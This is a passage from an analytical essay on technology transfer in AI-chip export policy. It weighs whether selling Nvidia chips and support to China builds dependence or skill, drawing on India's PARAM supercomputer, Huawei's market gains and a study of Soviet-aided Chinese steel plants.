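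US export rules on technology can cover service work as well as training. Under the 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a technician who used American know-how abroad could need a licence for the work even if they disclosed nothing to the customer.

### Old know-how, and know-how for use

Old know-how is still valuable to a buyer that is further behind, though sceptics can quote the task force's caveat that the know-how supplied with a product is usually dated. The task force also warned that passing on ordinary, accumulated know-how too early could give a lagging country the equivalent of a revolutionary advance. It wanted officials to compare what the country would gain at once with what it would soon learn anyway.

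The caveat also applies more to some kinds of know-how than to others. The reasoning behind a design may well predate the product's launch, but people keep learning how to use and maintain the product for as long as they have it, as the falling cost of jet engine maintenance shows. An application engineer who helps a customer with a three-year-old chip can bring three years of lessons from other customers.

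The other objection is that support teaches customers how to use a product, not how to make it. For AI chips this is largely right, since tuning a training program reveals very little about how to manufacture a processor. But knowing how to use one industry's product can be part of knowing how to manufacture another's. By 2022 SMIC had made chips in the advanced 7-nanometre class without any EUV machines, using "multi-patterning", which means exposing the most critical layers two, three or four times on a DUV machine. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that its next process, at 5 nanometres, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. SMIC did not have to learn how to build a lithography machine, but for a chipmaker, skill in using one is manufacturing know-how. Fedasiuk and Torres do not claim that ASML's engineers taught SMIC the technique,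 and the engineers may have had no part in it.

The weight the objection deserves therefore depends on what a government is trying to prevent. If it fears that China will become self-sufficient in chips, it has more reason to worry about ASML's technicians than about Nvidia's application engineers. Know-how for using chips matters most if the fear is what Chinese companies will do with AI models.

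## The view that sales keep a buyer dependent and bans make it learn

People who hold the third view care less about what a buyer learns from a chip or a visiting engineer than about whether it could manage if the seller stopped selling. For them, that ability is the know-how that matters. A country builds most of it at home, and it has little reason to make the effort while it can buy something better.

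Supporters of this view can accept much of the other two. The Bucy task force thought that buyers learn little about design from products. On this view, that is a reason to sell them, since a company that can buy good chips every year never has to learn to design its own. Application engineers may well pass on skill, but much of that skill is in using the supplier's product, which makes the product harder to give up.

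### What it costs to change supplier

If the cloud company with 1,024 Nvidia chips moved to another maker after two years, it could probably keep most of its code, because AI developers usually write in frameworks such as PyTorch, which run on several makers' chips. The main expense would be rewriting the small share of code that speed depends on, such as hand-tuned routines and the instructions for exchanging data between chips. The company's programmers wrote that code for CUDA. They would also have to check that a model trained on the new chips is as good as before, since slight differences in rounding can build up over weeks of training.

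The company also hired people because they knew CUDA, and some of what they have learned since then is useful only on Nvidia's products. Problems are easier to fix on a popular chip too, because a programmer who searches for an error message usually finds that someone has already solved the problem. On a less popular chip, the programmer may be the first person to see it.

These costs are largely fixed, so they matter most to small buyers. If the move takes 100 engineers one year, at $300,000 each, it costs $30 million. If the other maker's chips do the same work for 20 per cent less, a company that spends $50 million a year on chips would save $10 million a year and recover that cost in three years. A company that spends $1 billion a year would recover it in about two months. The largest Chinese buyers are therefore probably the least tied to Nvidia, and they are also the ones that can afford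 to develop an alternative. Alibaba and Baidu both have their own chip design businesses. AI systems that can rewrite code should make the move cheaper for everyone.

### What a ban changes

A ban doesn't make switching suppliers any easier, but it forces buyers to switch. It also solves a problem that buyers could hardly solve individually. New chips, like Bell Laboratories' telephone exchanges, have faults that show up only in real use. While Nvidia's chips are on sale, each Chinese company would rather let others find the faults in the Ascend chips made by the Chinese electronics company Huawei, Nvidia's main rival in China. Huawei then has few customers, hears about few faults and sells a worse product, which keeps customers away.

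If the United States stops Nvidia from selling to China, many Chinese companies have to turn to domestic suppliers at about the same time. The suppliers use the revenue to fund their next designs and the customers' complaints to improve their software. Huawei's engineers also gain experience with demanding programs, as they have with DeepSeek. If the ban later ends, Nvidia has to win these companies back from a rival that now benefits from the switching costs that used to protect Nvidia.

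This can only happen if a domestic supplier already makes something usable. If a country has no chip industry, a ban would leave its customers to buy from a third country or go without. The domestic supplier also needs a factory that can make enough chips, because it learns from the faults that customers report when they use them.

Even if a ban makes the buyer learn, the buyer may not benefit for years. Suppose a country would have bought a million foreign chips a year, but under a ban its own industry makes 200,000 equally good ones in the first year and doubles its output every year after that. Its total stock would stay below what it could have bought until the fifth year, or until the eighth if output grew by 50 per cent a year instead. Someone who thinks the next three years of AI will be decisive could therefore accept the third view's whole account of learning and still favour a ban.

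A buyer's dependence gives the seller leverage only if the buyer believes the seller might cut off supplies, and a buyer that believes this will start to prepare for a cutoff.

### The case for selling American technology everywhere

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a brief version of the argument to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The first principle in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) is that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The second is that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. Huang said that China, like every other global power, wants the most sophisticated chips. He also said that complying with export rules is essential to national security and that the government sets the policy.

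The statement neither argues that bans make China learn nor asks Congress to lift any particular control. Huang has been blunter elsewhere. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, he has repeatedly complained that US policy forces Nvidia to hand a Chinese AI chip market worth $50 billion to Huawei. Nvidia would have reason to complain about lost sales whether or not selling to China kept it dependent. But if the mechanism works as its supporters think, those lost sales give Huawei the customers it was missing.

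Huang's two principles also conflict. If America gets the best chips first and in the largest numbers, China can buy only older or fewer chips. Such an offer keeps a buyer dependent only if the chips are still clearly better than what the buyer could make, and a government that resents the terms may refuse it.

The senators showed little interest in dependence. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, says in his opening remarks that he wants the door to China "slammed shut" to advanced chips. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. Both were talking about what China could do with American chips now, while the third view is about what China will be able to do without them later.

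For markets outside China, the US government has adopted a version of the dependence argument as policy. Executive Order 14320 aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" by spreading American ones (Federal Register, 2025). The order assumes that most countries will depend on someone for AI. If an American supplier sells to them first, its customers will build up code, staff and habits around American products, which a Chinese rival will have to overcome.

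The order calls for "full stack" packages. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that each package had to include hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the name the government now uses.) The Commerce Department announced the first 33 groups of companies in November 2026. American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments and customers a menu of these packages, and chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quotes the requirement that deals meet security standards approved by the United States.

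A full package should tie a buyer more tightly than chips alone, because the buyer would have to replace or rework several layers to leave. That advantage shrinks in the programme's second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November and lets companies apply for single deals without offering the full stack. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) also warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A customer that was already going to buy American chips does not become more dependent by buying them through a government programme.

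### India's Cray and the PARAM

Supporters of this view often point to India. *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), gives the simplest version of the story. In the mid-1980s India planned to buy an American supercomputer to predict the weather. The United States refused to sell it, so in 1988 the Indian government set up C-DAC, which delivered its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

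The refusal was partial. India wanted the X-MP/24, a two-processor computer made by the American company Cray Research. American officials worried that the technology might reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, they had at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. Some officials were more willing to sell older models. N. Seshagiri, who ran computer development for the Indian government, compared this to pulling something out of a garbage pit.

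India still settled for less. In October 1987, the two governments signed agreements that cleared the way for India to buy the one-processor Cray X-MP/14, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India's weather service got the machine. C-DAC opened in August 1988, ten months after the United States had agreed to sell.

So the refusal cannot be the whole explanation. In *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, L. M. Patnaik of the Indian Institute of Science attributes India's 1987 decision to build a supercomputer mainly to delays in getting the Cray and a firm belief that India could develop such technology itself. The delays probably affected the timing and made it easier to find the money. The belief alone might have led to something similar a few years later.

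C-DAC had three years and 375 million rupees, about $12 million, and started almost from scratch. Its engineers linked up to 256 transputers, small processors from the British company Inmos that had built-in connections to one another, and divided each calculation among them. They did not try to copy the Cray, which got its speed from a very fast and expensive processor. According to Patnaik, "only the chips were imported". The engineers had a 64-processor prototype in barely two years and the full machine in 1991, after more than 300 person-years of work and over a million lines of code.

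The PARAM was rated at one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second, but it ran real programs at 100 to 200 million, 10 to 20 per cent of its rating. C-DAC trained more than 200 scientists and engineers to use the machine and helped them divide programs written for ordinary computers among its processors. By the end of 1992 it had a staff of 200. It then replaced the transputers with faster Intel processors and later with processors from Sun Microsystems. It kept the same programming environment when it moved to Intel, so users could transfer their programs easily. C-DAC had learned to design the programming environment, which is the part that makes it hard for a buyer to switch suppliers, and could change chip suppliers without replacing it.

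India learned to design and build computers and to write the software for them, but it did not learn to make processors, and each new PARAM still depended on a foreign chip. China's problem is harder because the controls cover the chips themselves, whereas India could build a supercomputer out of parts that anyone could buy.

That also makes it likely that India would have reached supercomputer speeds anyway. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judged that American controls worked until the mid to late 1980s because the machines were large and few and needed prolonged support from the maker. After that, people could reach supercomputer speeds in other ways, and by 1995 they could do so by linking widely available processors. India began just as this became practical. Several other Indian laboratories, including the National Aerospace Laboratory,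 were building parallel machines at the same time.

The conditions attached to the sale are better evidence that controls made India learn. The United States did not allow India to use a Cray for space or nuclear research. According to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, this led the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defence research body to develop their own supercomputers. A sale with such conditions may keep the weather service dependent while the military and nuclear laboratories, which worry the seller most, learn to manage without imported machines.

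A second Cray sale fell through. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes a $10 million machine that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science about three years earlier. Officials in Washington argued for two years over safeguards against its use for nuclear weapons, and India withdrew in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer. By then C-DAC had sold PARAMs to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and to two Russian institutes, for about $350,000 each. Auerbach wrote that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. If that figure compares rated speeds, and the new model lost the same share of its rated speed as the first one did, the real advantage was more like three to six times.

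India already had the PARAM when this sale collapsed, so the collapse cannot have caused it. More plausibly, having the PARAM made it easier for India to walk away from the deal.

Lisa Kjaer of Cray said that the American government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the episode vindicated the policy. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell them an assault rifle. Both agreed that India had learned to build its own machine, but Kjaer was comparing this with an India that kept buying from Cray, and Milhollin with an India that had much faster computers for designing weapons.

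The Indian developers also made the dependence argument, from the buyer's side. When Cray returned to the Indian market in 1996, V. P. Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, told Down To Earth that the Americans did not want a supercomputer industry to develop in India. C-DAC had sold about 30 PARAMs by then. In Business Standard's *C-Dac Develops Supercomputer*, a C-DAC executive said the organization expected no challenge from Cray. Once a buyer has its own supplier, that supplier has an interest in keeping imports out, so a ban's effects may outlast the ban.

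### China's chips since 2022

China's own AI chips have gained ground quickly since the United States restricted sales in October 2022. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI accelerators (processors specialised for training and running AI models) shipped to China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year before. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. According to the Phoenix article on the figures, Nvidia had 34 per cent of the market, Huawei 28, Alibaba's T-Head 7, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracked shipped more than they had a year earlier.

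Eric Xu of Huawei went further and said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. But ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. IDC's count is therefore probably the better guide, at least for the first half of the year.

This is roughly what the third view predicts. Huawei replaced only part of Nvidia's lost business, however. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Other Chinese makers filled some of the gap, and some buyers may have gone without or rented computing power abroad.

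Chip counts are also a poor measure of compute. If the average Huawei chip did half the work of the average Nvidia chip, Huawei's 572,000 would supply only as much compute as 286,000 of Nvidia's. But IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which US rules keep out of China. If most of the Nvidia chips were the weaker ones designed to stay under earlier US limits, Huawei may have supplied as much compute as Nvidia or more.

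How the chips are used is a better sign of their performance. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese makers held more than half of their home market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, so it depends heavily on the software stack and on how reliably the chips exchange data. Running a finished model is usually less demanding. Chinese companies seem to have switched to domestic chips first for the work where switching was easiest.

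Huawei is trying to close that gap partly with software. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) described Huawei's goal as making sure that Ascend can run every AI model. In a press release in autumn 2026, Huawei promised a design that makes a million processors work as one computer. C-DAC took the same approach with its transputers, using many weaker processors in place of a few strong ones. The PARAM's 10 to 20 per cent shows how much speed this can waste, although engineers have had 35 years to improve the technique.

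### What China would have done anyway

China was working towards self-sufficiency in chips long before the United States imposed controls on AI chips in October 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national fund to invest in the chip industry. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018 and wrote its own software for them. The 2022 controls therefore cannot explain why Huawei decided to compete with Nvidia, though they may explain why it gained so many customers. Huawei was also under American restrictions before 2022. The United States restricted sales to it in 2019, and in 2020 cut it off from TSMC, which had been making its chips. A comparison of Huawei before and after 2022 is therefore a comparison between lighter and heavier restrictions.

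The timing also makes it hard to tell how much the controls contributed to the growth in Chinese chip sales. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls, and demand for AI chips then rose worldwide. Li attributes the growing demand for Chinese accelerators to China's rapid construction of AI infrastructure. In a market growing that fast, Chinese makers would probably have sold far more chips even if Nvidia had been free to sell any of its chips in China.

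We can't show that the ban caused the growth, because we can't observe what the same companies would have done without it, and no other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison. Large American companies offer a partial one. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, although US law has never stopped them from buying Nvidia's. They wanted to save money and avoid waiting for scarce chips, and Alibaba and Baidu had the same reasons. But the American companies also kept buying Nvidia's chips in enormous numbers. This suggests that big buyers look for alternatives with or without a ban, and that a ban mostly affects how far and how fast they switch.

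The Chinese government has also kept Nvidia's chips out. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline partly to Beijing, which promotes local chips and makes Chinese companies get approval even for Nvidia imports that American rules allow. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) attributes the shift to Chinese chips to both geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance.

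Beijing's influence on Nvidia's sales has been clearest in the past year. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences case by case for chips as fast as the H200, which is much faster than anything it had let Nvidia sell to China in the previous two years. Nvidia's shipments still fell by 44 per cent, when they should have risen if American rules had been the main limit. American officials may have been slow to grant licences, so this isn't conclusive, but it fits the idea that Beijing's choices now matter a great deal.

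A defender of the third view can reply that the ban caused those choices. Chinese officials have seen the United States cut off Huawei and then the whole country, and they have good reason to expect it to happen again. This is plausible, although the 2014 fund suggests that they were already wary. But if the reply is right, the Chinese government will not let its companies become dependent a second time. That weakens the case for resuming sales now, even if the third view was a good argument against imposing the ban in 2022.

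The chip ban sends customers to Huawei, but the controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can supply. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturers have to make advanced chips slowly and with low yields. The growth in Huawei's shipments therefore reflects both policies, and might have been much faster if China could have bought the machines. The dependence argument also applies to the machines, since refusing to sell them gives China a reason to develop its own lithography.

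Chinese users have also gotten around the ban. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang admitted to senators that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. At the same hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Developers who do this keep writing for CUDA and send no complaints to Huawei, which weakens the pressure to learn. These reports are also some of the best available evidence about dependence because, if they are right, some Chinese developers still go to considerable trouble to use Nvidia's chips four years after the ban gave them a strong reason to learn to do without them.

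## Whether machines without training build lasting skill

The three views are hard to test on chips because suppliers sell chips and support together, and the customers who get the most support are often the ones who were already skilled. A fair test would follow many similar buyers for decades. Some would get machines and training, some only machines and some neither, for reasons unrelated to how promising they were. Soviet aid to China in the 1950s came close to this by accident. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses that aid to compare 304 Chinese steel plants, with yearly records from 1949 to 2000.

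### How the aid stopped halfway

In 1950 the new People's Republic of China signed a treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union, which then agreed to help it build a set of large industrial complexes called the "156 Projects", of which the two governments eventually approved 139. The projects cost about $80 billion in 2020 prices, equal to 46 per cent of China's GDP in 1949, and almost half of the investment went to steel. The 20 steel complexes contained 304 plants, each intended to be a copy of one of 14 plants in the Soviet Union.

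The Soviet Union promised every plant machinery, equipment and blueprints, which in steel were among the best in the world. It also promised a team of Soviet experts who would stay for about three years and train the plant's engineers, supervisors and technicians. This was large-scale active transfer, and it covered far more than how to run a particular furnace. The engineers would take classes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, planning and production methods, and the supervisors would learn statistics and quality control.

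Almost all the Soviet equipment and training arrived late. Soviet factories lacked the capacity to make the custom equipment, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of it. The experts first had to learn to use the machines themselves, because few Soviet plants had them yet, and then wait for their translators to learn Chinese. China needed steel immediately, so it opened every plant with old Chinese equipment that it planned to replace. In July 1960, after a long political and ideological quarrel, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. By then 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

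### Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan

The steel complexes at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to get a copy of the Red October blast furnace plant in Volgograd. Because the Soviet furnaces were going to be late, Chinese experts started all three plants with old electric furnaces that factories around Qingdao no longer used. The Soviet Union shipped the new furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan in 1957. Soon afterwards a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan, and the replacement never came. Soviet experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before reaching Tangshan.

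Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries for decades, visited Chinese steel plants in the early 1960s. At Baotou he found good steel and systematic quality control throughout the plant. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but he wrote that its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking". Its products had many flaws, and it scrapped an enormous amount of them. Taiyuan looked new from a distance, but its equipment was like that of a 1930s factory.

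Of the three, Tangshan is closest to the case of a customer who buys the machines and never sees an engineer. Its workers could run the furnace, but they seem to have had no good way to catch mistakes in time. Where Soviet experts did teach, they introduced a sampling routine that cut the time needed to analyze molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could check quality during production and not only at the end.

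### How the comparison works

Clark's visits alone can't tell us whether training made the difference, since Baotou might simply have had better managers. Giorcelli and Li therefore compared all 304 plants with an equation that, in simplified form, is

log(output) = plant effect + year effect + β(k) × machinery + γ(k) × training + error

"Machinery" is 1 if the plant received Soviet machinery and 0 otherwise, "training" is 1 if it also received training, and k is the number of years since the transfer, or since the date the plant should have received it. The plant effect absorbs permanent differences between plants, such as a good site, and the year effect absorbs anything that affected all the plants in a given year. β(k) measures how far plants with machinery alone were ahead of plants with neither, and γ(k) measures how far trained plants were ahead of those with machinery alone. If the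 three groups made 100, 110 and 130 tons, the machinery effect would be 10 per cent and the training effect a further 18 per cent, because 130 is 18 per cent more than 110.

These numbers measure the effect of the aid only if the plants would otherwise have developed alike. China could not easily have steered the aid to favoured plants, because Soviet factories built each set of machinery for a particular plant, the experts had learned to operate only those machines, and the translators had learned the vocabulary of a single project. In the year before the transfer, the three groups had almost the same output, productivity and mix of workers, and their output had followed the same trend for five years. The plants that ended up with nothing had been scheduled to receive their machinery slightly earlier, on average, than the others.

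Giorcelli and Li also looked for later favouritism and found no significant differences between the groups in raw materials, production quotas, government loans or the turnover of local officials. The results hold when they leave out Manchuria, where some plants stood on the sites of Japanese steelworks.

### What could undermine it

The groups could still differ in ways that nobody recorded. All the plants ran old equipment during the waiting years, so their records from that time are little help in judging which managers would run a modern plant well. If those managers were also good at getting Soviet officials to answer their letters, the estimated effect of the training would include the effect of their skill.

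The Soviet experts also helped choose sites and direct construction, so some of the trained plants' advantage in the first few years may have come from better installation of the machinery. That is unlikely to explain why the advantage kept growing for decades.

The reliability of the data is a bigger worry, because Chinese factories had reasons to exaggerate their results and the government had reasons to tamper with statistics. Giorcelli and Li relied on internal reports that others in the industry had checked, and used separate ministry archives to track the adoption of new technology. They argue that after the Sino-Soviet split, Chinese officials would, if anything, have wanted to play down what Soviet aid had achieved.

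Some of the published figures look odd. Giorcelli and Li's manuscript gives the average plant's output before the transfer as about 600 million tons of steel, more than the whole world made in a year at that time. A wrong unit would not affect percentage comparisons. It is harder to explain why output varied by only about 3 per cent from plant to plant when the number of employees varied by about 30 per cent. Giorcelli and Li suggest that the old Chinese equipment evened out the differences. Alternatively, the plants may have reported figures close to what the planners had asked for. If so, the similarity between the groups before the transfer is weaker evidence than it seems.

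### Forty years of results

For the first two years, the plants that had received only machinery did not make significantly more steel than the plants that had received nothing, probably because their workers did not know how to operate the machines. After seven years they were making 12 per cent more, but their lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Their productivity (the part of output that labour, capital and materials do not explain) followed a similar path and was never more than about 7 per cent ahead. In an earlier summary of the research, Giorcelli and Li estimated the life of the machinery at 20 years. So the untrained plants benefited from the machinery until it wore out or became obsolete, but gained little that lasted longer.

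The trained plants were 7.9 per cent ahead of the plants with machinery alone after two years, 19.1 per cent after 20 and 48.7 per cent after 40. By those figures, they gained about 10 per cent on the untrained plants between years 2 and 20, and another 25 per cent over the next 20 years. Most of the plants were due to receive their machinery in the late 1950s, so the later period roughly coincides with China's opening to foreign trade from 1978, when plants could also begin to keep more of their profits. The trained plants were better placed to use these freedoms, but without the reforms the gap after 40 years might have been much smaller.

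The yearly results suggest how the training worked. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the trained plants and those with machinery alone.

| Measure | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maintenance jobs planned in advance | +15 | +29 | +30 |
| Share of working hours lost to unexpected stoppages | −18 | −20 | −22 |
| Plants using basic oxygen converters | +25 | +35 | +65 |
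| Plants using continuous casting | +2 (not significant) | +27 | +78 |

The trained plants were looking after their machines better within five years. Replacing the machines took longer. A basic oxygen converter makes steel by blowing oxygen through molten iron, and continuous casting turns molten steel directly into slabs, without separate moulds. By the late 1960s these methods had made the Soviet equipment obsolete. The trained plants developed them in China, at a time when the country had very little contact with foreign suppliers, while the plants with machinery alone were no more likely to adopt them than the plants with nothing. (The measure only records whether a plant used a method at all, so a plant with one small caster counts as much as one that had converted completely.)

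Money does not explain the difference, since all three groups could keep a similar share of their profits, and Giorcelli and Li calculate that an average plant could have paid for both methods with about six years of the profits it kept. The Soviet training had encouraged plants to set up research laboratories, and the trained plants later opened schools for technicians. The schools mattered especially during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when most advanced education in China stopped.

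Skill also spread to neighbouring plants. The steel complexes included 684 other plants that were never due to receive Soviet aid. Those that traded with trained plants later produced about 20 per cent more than those that traded with plants that had only machinery. The Bucy task force had expected know-how to spread like this. However, Giorcelli and Li cite a study by Stephan Heblich and colleagues, who found that counties with a 156 Project were well ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost the whole advantage by 2010, because they had specialised too much and innovated too little.

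The results may also hold outside steel. Across all the industries the projects covered, firms with training had 42 per cent more value added in 1985 than firms with machinery alone. But Giorcelli and Li had no yearly records from before the transfer for the other industries, so they could not check that the two groups of firms there had started at the same level.

### Italian managers and American machines

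No Chinese plant received training without machinery, so the study cannot measure the effect of training alone. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied an American programme in which some firms received only training. The programme was part of the Marshall Plan, which paid for the rebuilding of Western Europe after the Second World War. Between 1952 and 1958 the United States arranged for Italian managers to train at American firms. It also helped Italian firms buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans (Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*).

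An unexpected budget cut forced the programme to leave out many firms, which Giorcelli used as her comparison group. There were 6,065 eligible firms in five pilot regions, according to the online appendix to her article. Firms that sent managers to America did better than the excluded firms for at least 15 years. Firms that got new machines also improved, but their gains flattened out. She found that management training and machines were each worth more to a firm that had the other.

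This supports the Chinese result with evidence from a market economy, where firms could choose what to make and could go bankrupt. It also suggests that training managers can help firms even without new machines. But firms chose whether to apply for training or machines, so comparing each group with the excluded firms is safer than comparing the two groups with each other. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since Giorcelli worked on both and designed them in much the same way.

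The gain from machines leveled off in Italy but disappeared in China. One possible reason is that Italian firms could keep buying better machines and hiring people who knew how to use them. Chinese plants could do neither for almost 20 years.

The Italian managers also learned a different kind of skill. They went to study how American firms ran their businesses, and that skill does not wear out when a machine does. US export rules would hardly restrict such general competence today.

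### What teaching costs

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, defined the cost of passing on know-how as the value of the resources needed to transfer a given manufacturing technology successfully from a plant in one country to a plant in another. His average of 19 per cent of project costs, mentioned earlier, includes the cost of sending and absorbing methods of organisation, quality control and manufacturing procedures. It excludes the knowledge contained in machines, blueprints and technical specifications, as von Hippel points out. It therefore covers roughly what the Soviet experts brought to Baotou, but not what Tangshan received.

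*International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2004) reports a much higher average transfer cost for machinery, at 36 per cent. Keller describes the projects as transfers from multinational parents to their own subsidiaries. The parents wanted the subsidiaries to learn, so the expense can't have come from guarding secrets. Keller attributes it to tacit knowledge, which people usually have to teach face to face, and that means paying for travel and time.

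Teece studied only 26 projects, and a high cost can mean either that the buyer learned a lot or that it learned slowly. Still, his figures give a rough idea of the effort needed to transfer manufacturing know-how when both sides are trying. Suppose the cloud company's 128 servers are part of a $40 million project. At Teece's average, transferring the know-how would cost $7.6 million, enough to pay 25 engineers $300,000 each for a year. At the same rate, an application engineer who stays for a month costs $25,000. Learning to use a chip should take much less teaching than learning to run a factory, but a one-month visit is unlikely to do what the Soviet experts did in three years.

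### From blast furnaces to chips

AI chips become outdated within a few years, so if the Chinese pattern holds, the gain from buying chips without training would fade much sooner than 20 years. In the trained plants, the skills that outlasted the machines were checking quality early, planning maintenance, developing the next process, and training new staff. The plants could use all of these on furnaces that the Soviet experts had never seen. In an AI company, the nearest equivalent is probably general skill at running large training jobs, not familiarity with one supplier's software.

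The Soviet experts taught steelworkers to make steel, using machines designed for the purpose. An AI company uses its chips to make models, so the steel study is better evidence about whether support could make a customer better at training models than about whether it could teach the customer to make chips. Keller calls importing a good a relatively weak form of technology diffusion.

The trained steel plants learned to build the continuous casting furnaces that replaced their imported Soviet ones, so users can become makers of their own equipment. But these plants had three years of training, access to Soviet designs and many years of practice. A steel plant is also better suited to building furnaces than a data centre is to building chips.

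Other differences suggest that training matters less for today's buyers. In 1957 fewer than 35 per cent of the engineers and technicians in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school, and after 1960 they could get almost no help from abroad. Leading Chinese AI companies employ people with advanced degrees, who can learn a great deal without Nvidia's engineers. The gap between customers with and without support should be smaller than the one between Baotou and Tangshan, perhaps much smaller.

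The steel plants' experience suggests that a ban pushes a buyer to innovate only if the buyer already has enough skill. The split of 1960 was in effect a ban, and a Western embargo lasted until at least 1978, so no plant could import a replacement for its Soviet machinery. The trained plants developed new equipment, while the other plants had the same need but did not manage it. All the plants were cut off, so the study cannot show what any of them would have done if imports had continued. China's large AI and chip companies are now much more like the trained plants.

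In steel, a supplier's teaching made customers less tied to the supplier, which is also the opposite of what supporters of the dependence argument would expect. When Chinese plants could buy Western equipment after 1978, the Soviet-trained plants bought less of it than untrained plants did to replace existing machinery, and more of it to add to what they had. They also exported 34 per cent more steel to the West. One reason may be that the Soviet experts taught general engineering, whereas Nvidia's engineers mostly help customers with Nvidia's own products.

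For someone who thinks the next few years of AI will be decisive, the early results matter much more than a lead that took 40 years to build. After two years, machinery alone had brought no significant gain, and the trained plants were already 7.9 per cent ahead of those with machinery alone. Even this probably doesn't transfer directly to AI, because a skilled customer can start using a new cluster within days, while the untrained steel plants needed more than two years to gain anything from their furnaces.

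## Whether a buyer can learn to make a product by taking it apart

A buyer who gets no training can still take the product apart and study it. OTA defined this practice, reverse engineering, as "the deduction of the techniques of manufacture from examination of the product itself". Engineers also use the term for working out a product's design. The distinction matters for chips because a good laboratory can recover most of a chip's design but very little of how the factory made it.

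### What a laboratory finds in a chip

To take a chip apart, a laboratory dissolves the packaging in acid, then polishes the bare chip down one layer at a time, photographing each layer with an electron microscope, until it reaches the transistors. Software lines up the pictures and traces every wire to list how the transistors connect, and engineers sort the list into circuits they recognise, such as adders and memory cells. They also slice through a few transistors to measure their shape and identify the elements in each film. Companies such as TechInsights in Canada do this commercially, and American law has expressly allowed people to copy a chip's layout for study since 1984.

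The size of a modern chip makes copying its layout slow but not impossible. Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion transistors on roughly 800 square millimetres of silicon. Photographing one layer at a resolution of 5 nanometres would take 32 trillion pixels, or nearly three weeks for a microscope that records 20 million pixels a second. A laboratory with ten such microscopes could photograph 15 layers in about a month. Understanding what the circuits do would take much longer, although AI systems that can interpret circuits should shorten the work.

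The H200's layout would be of little use in another factory. Designers draw a chip to the rules of one manufacturing process, which set how narrow the wires can be and how close together they can run. TSMC makes the H200 with EUV machines. SMIC has none, so it would have to redraw the chip for its own process, and the result would probably be larger or slower.

The buyer also can't tell from the chip which recipe the factory used. To etch a trench, a factory chooses the gases, pressure, temperature, plasma power and time. Many combinations can produce a trench of the right shape, and the microscope shows only the trench. Some combinations work on nearly every chip, while others fail often. Suppose two factories make a chip that needs 1,000 steps. If each step ruins one chip in 10,000 at the first factory, about 90 per cent of its chips survive. If each step ruins one in 1,000 at the second,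 only 37 per cent do. Good chips from the two factories could look identical under the microscope. The buyer receives only chips that passed their tests, while the failed ones, which would teach it more about the process, stay at the factory.

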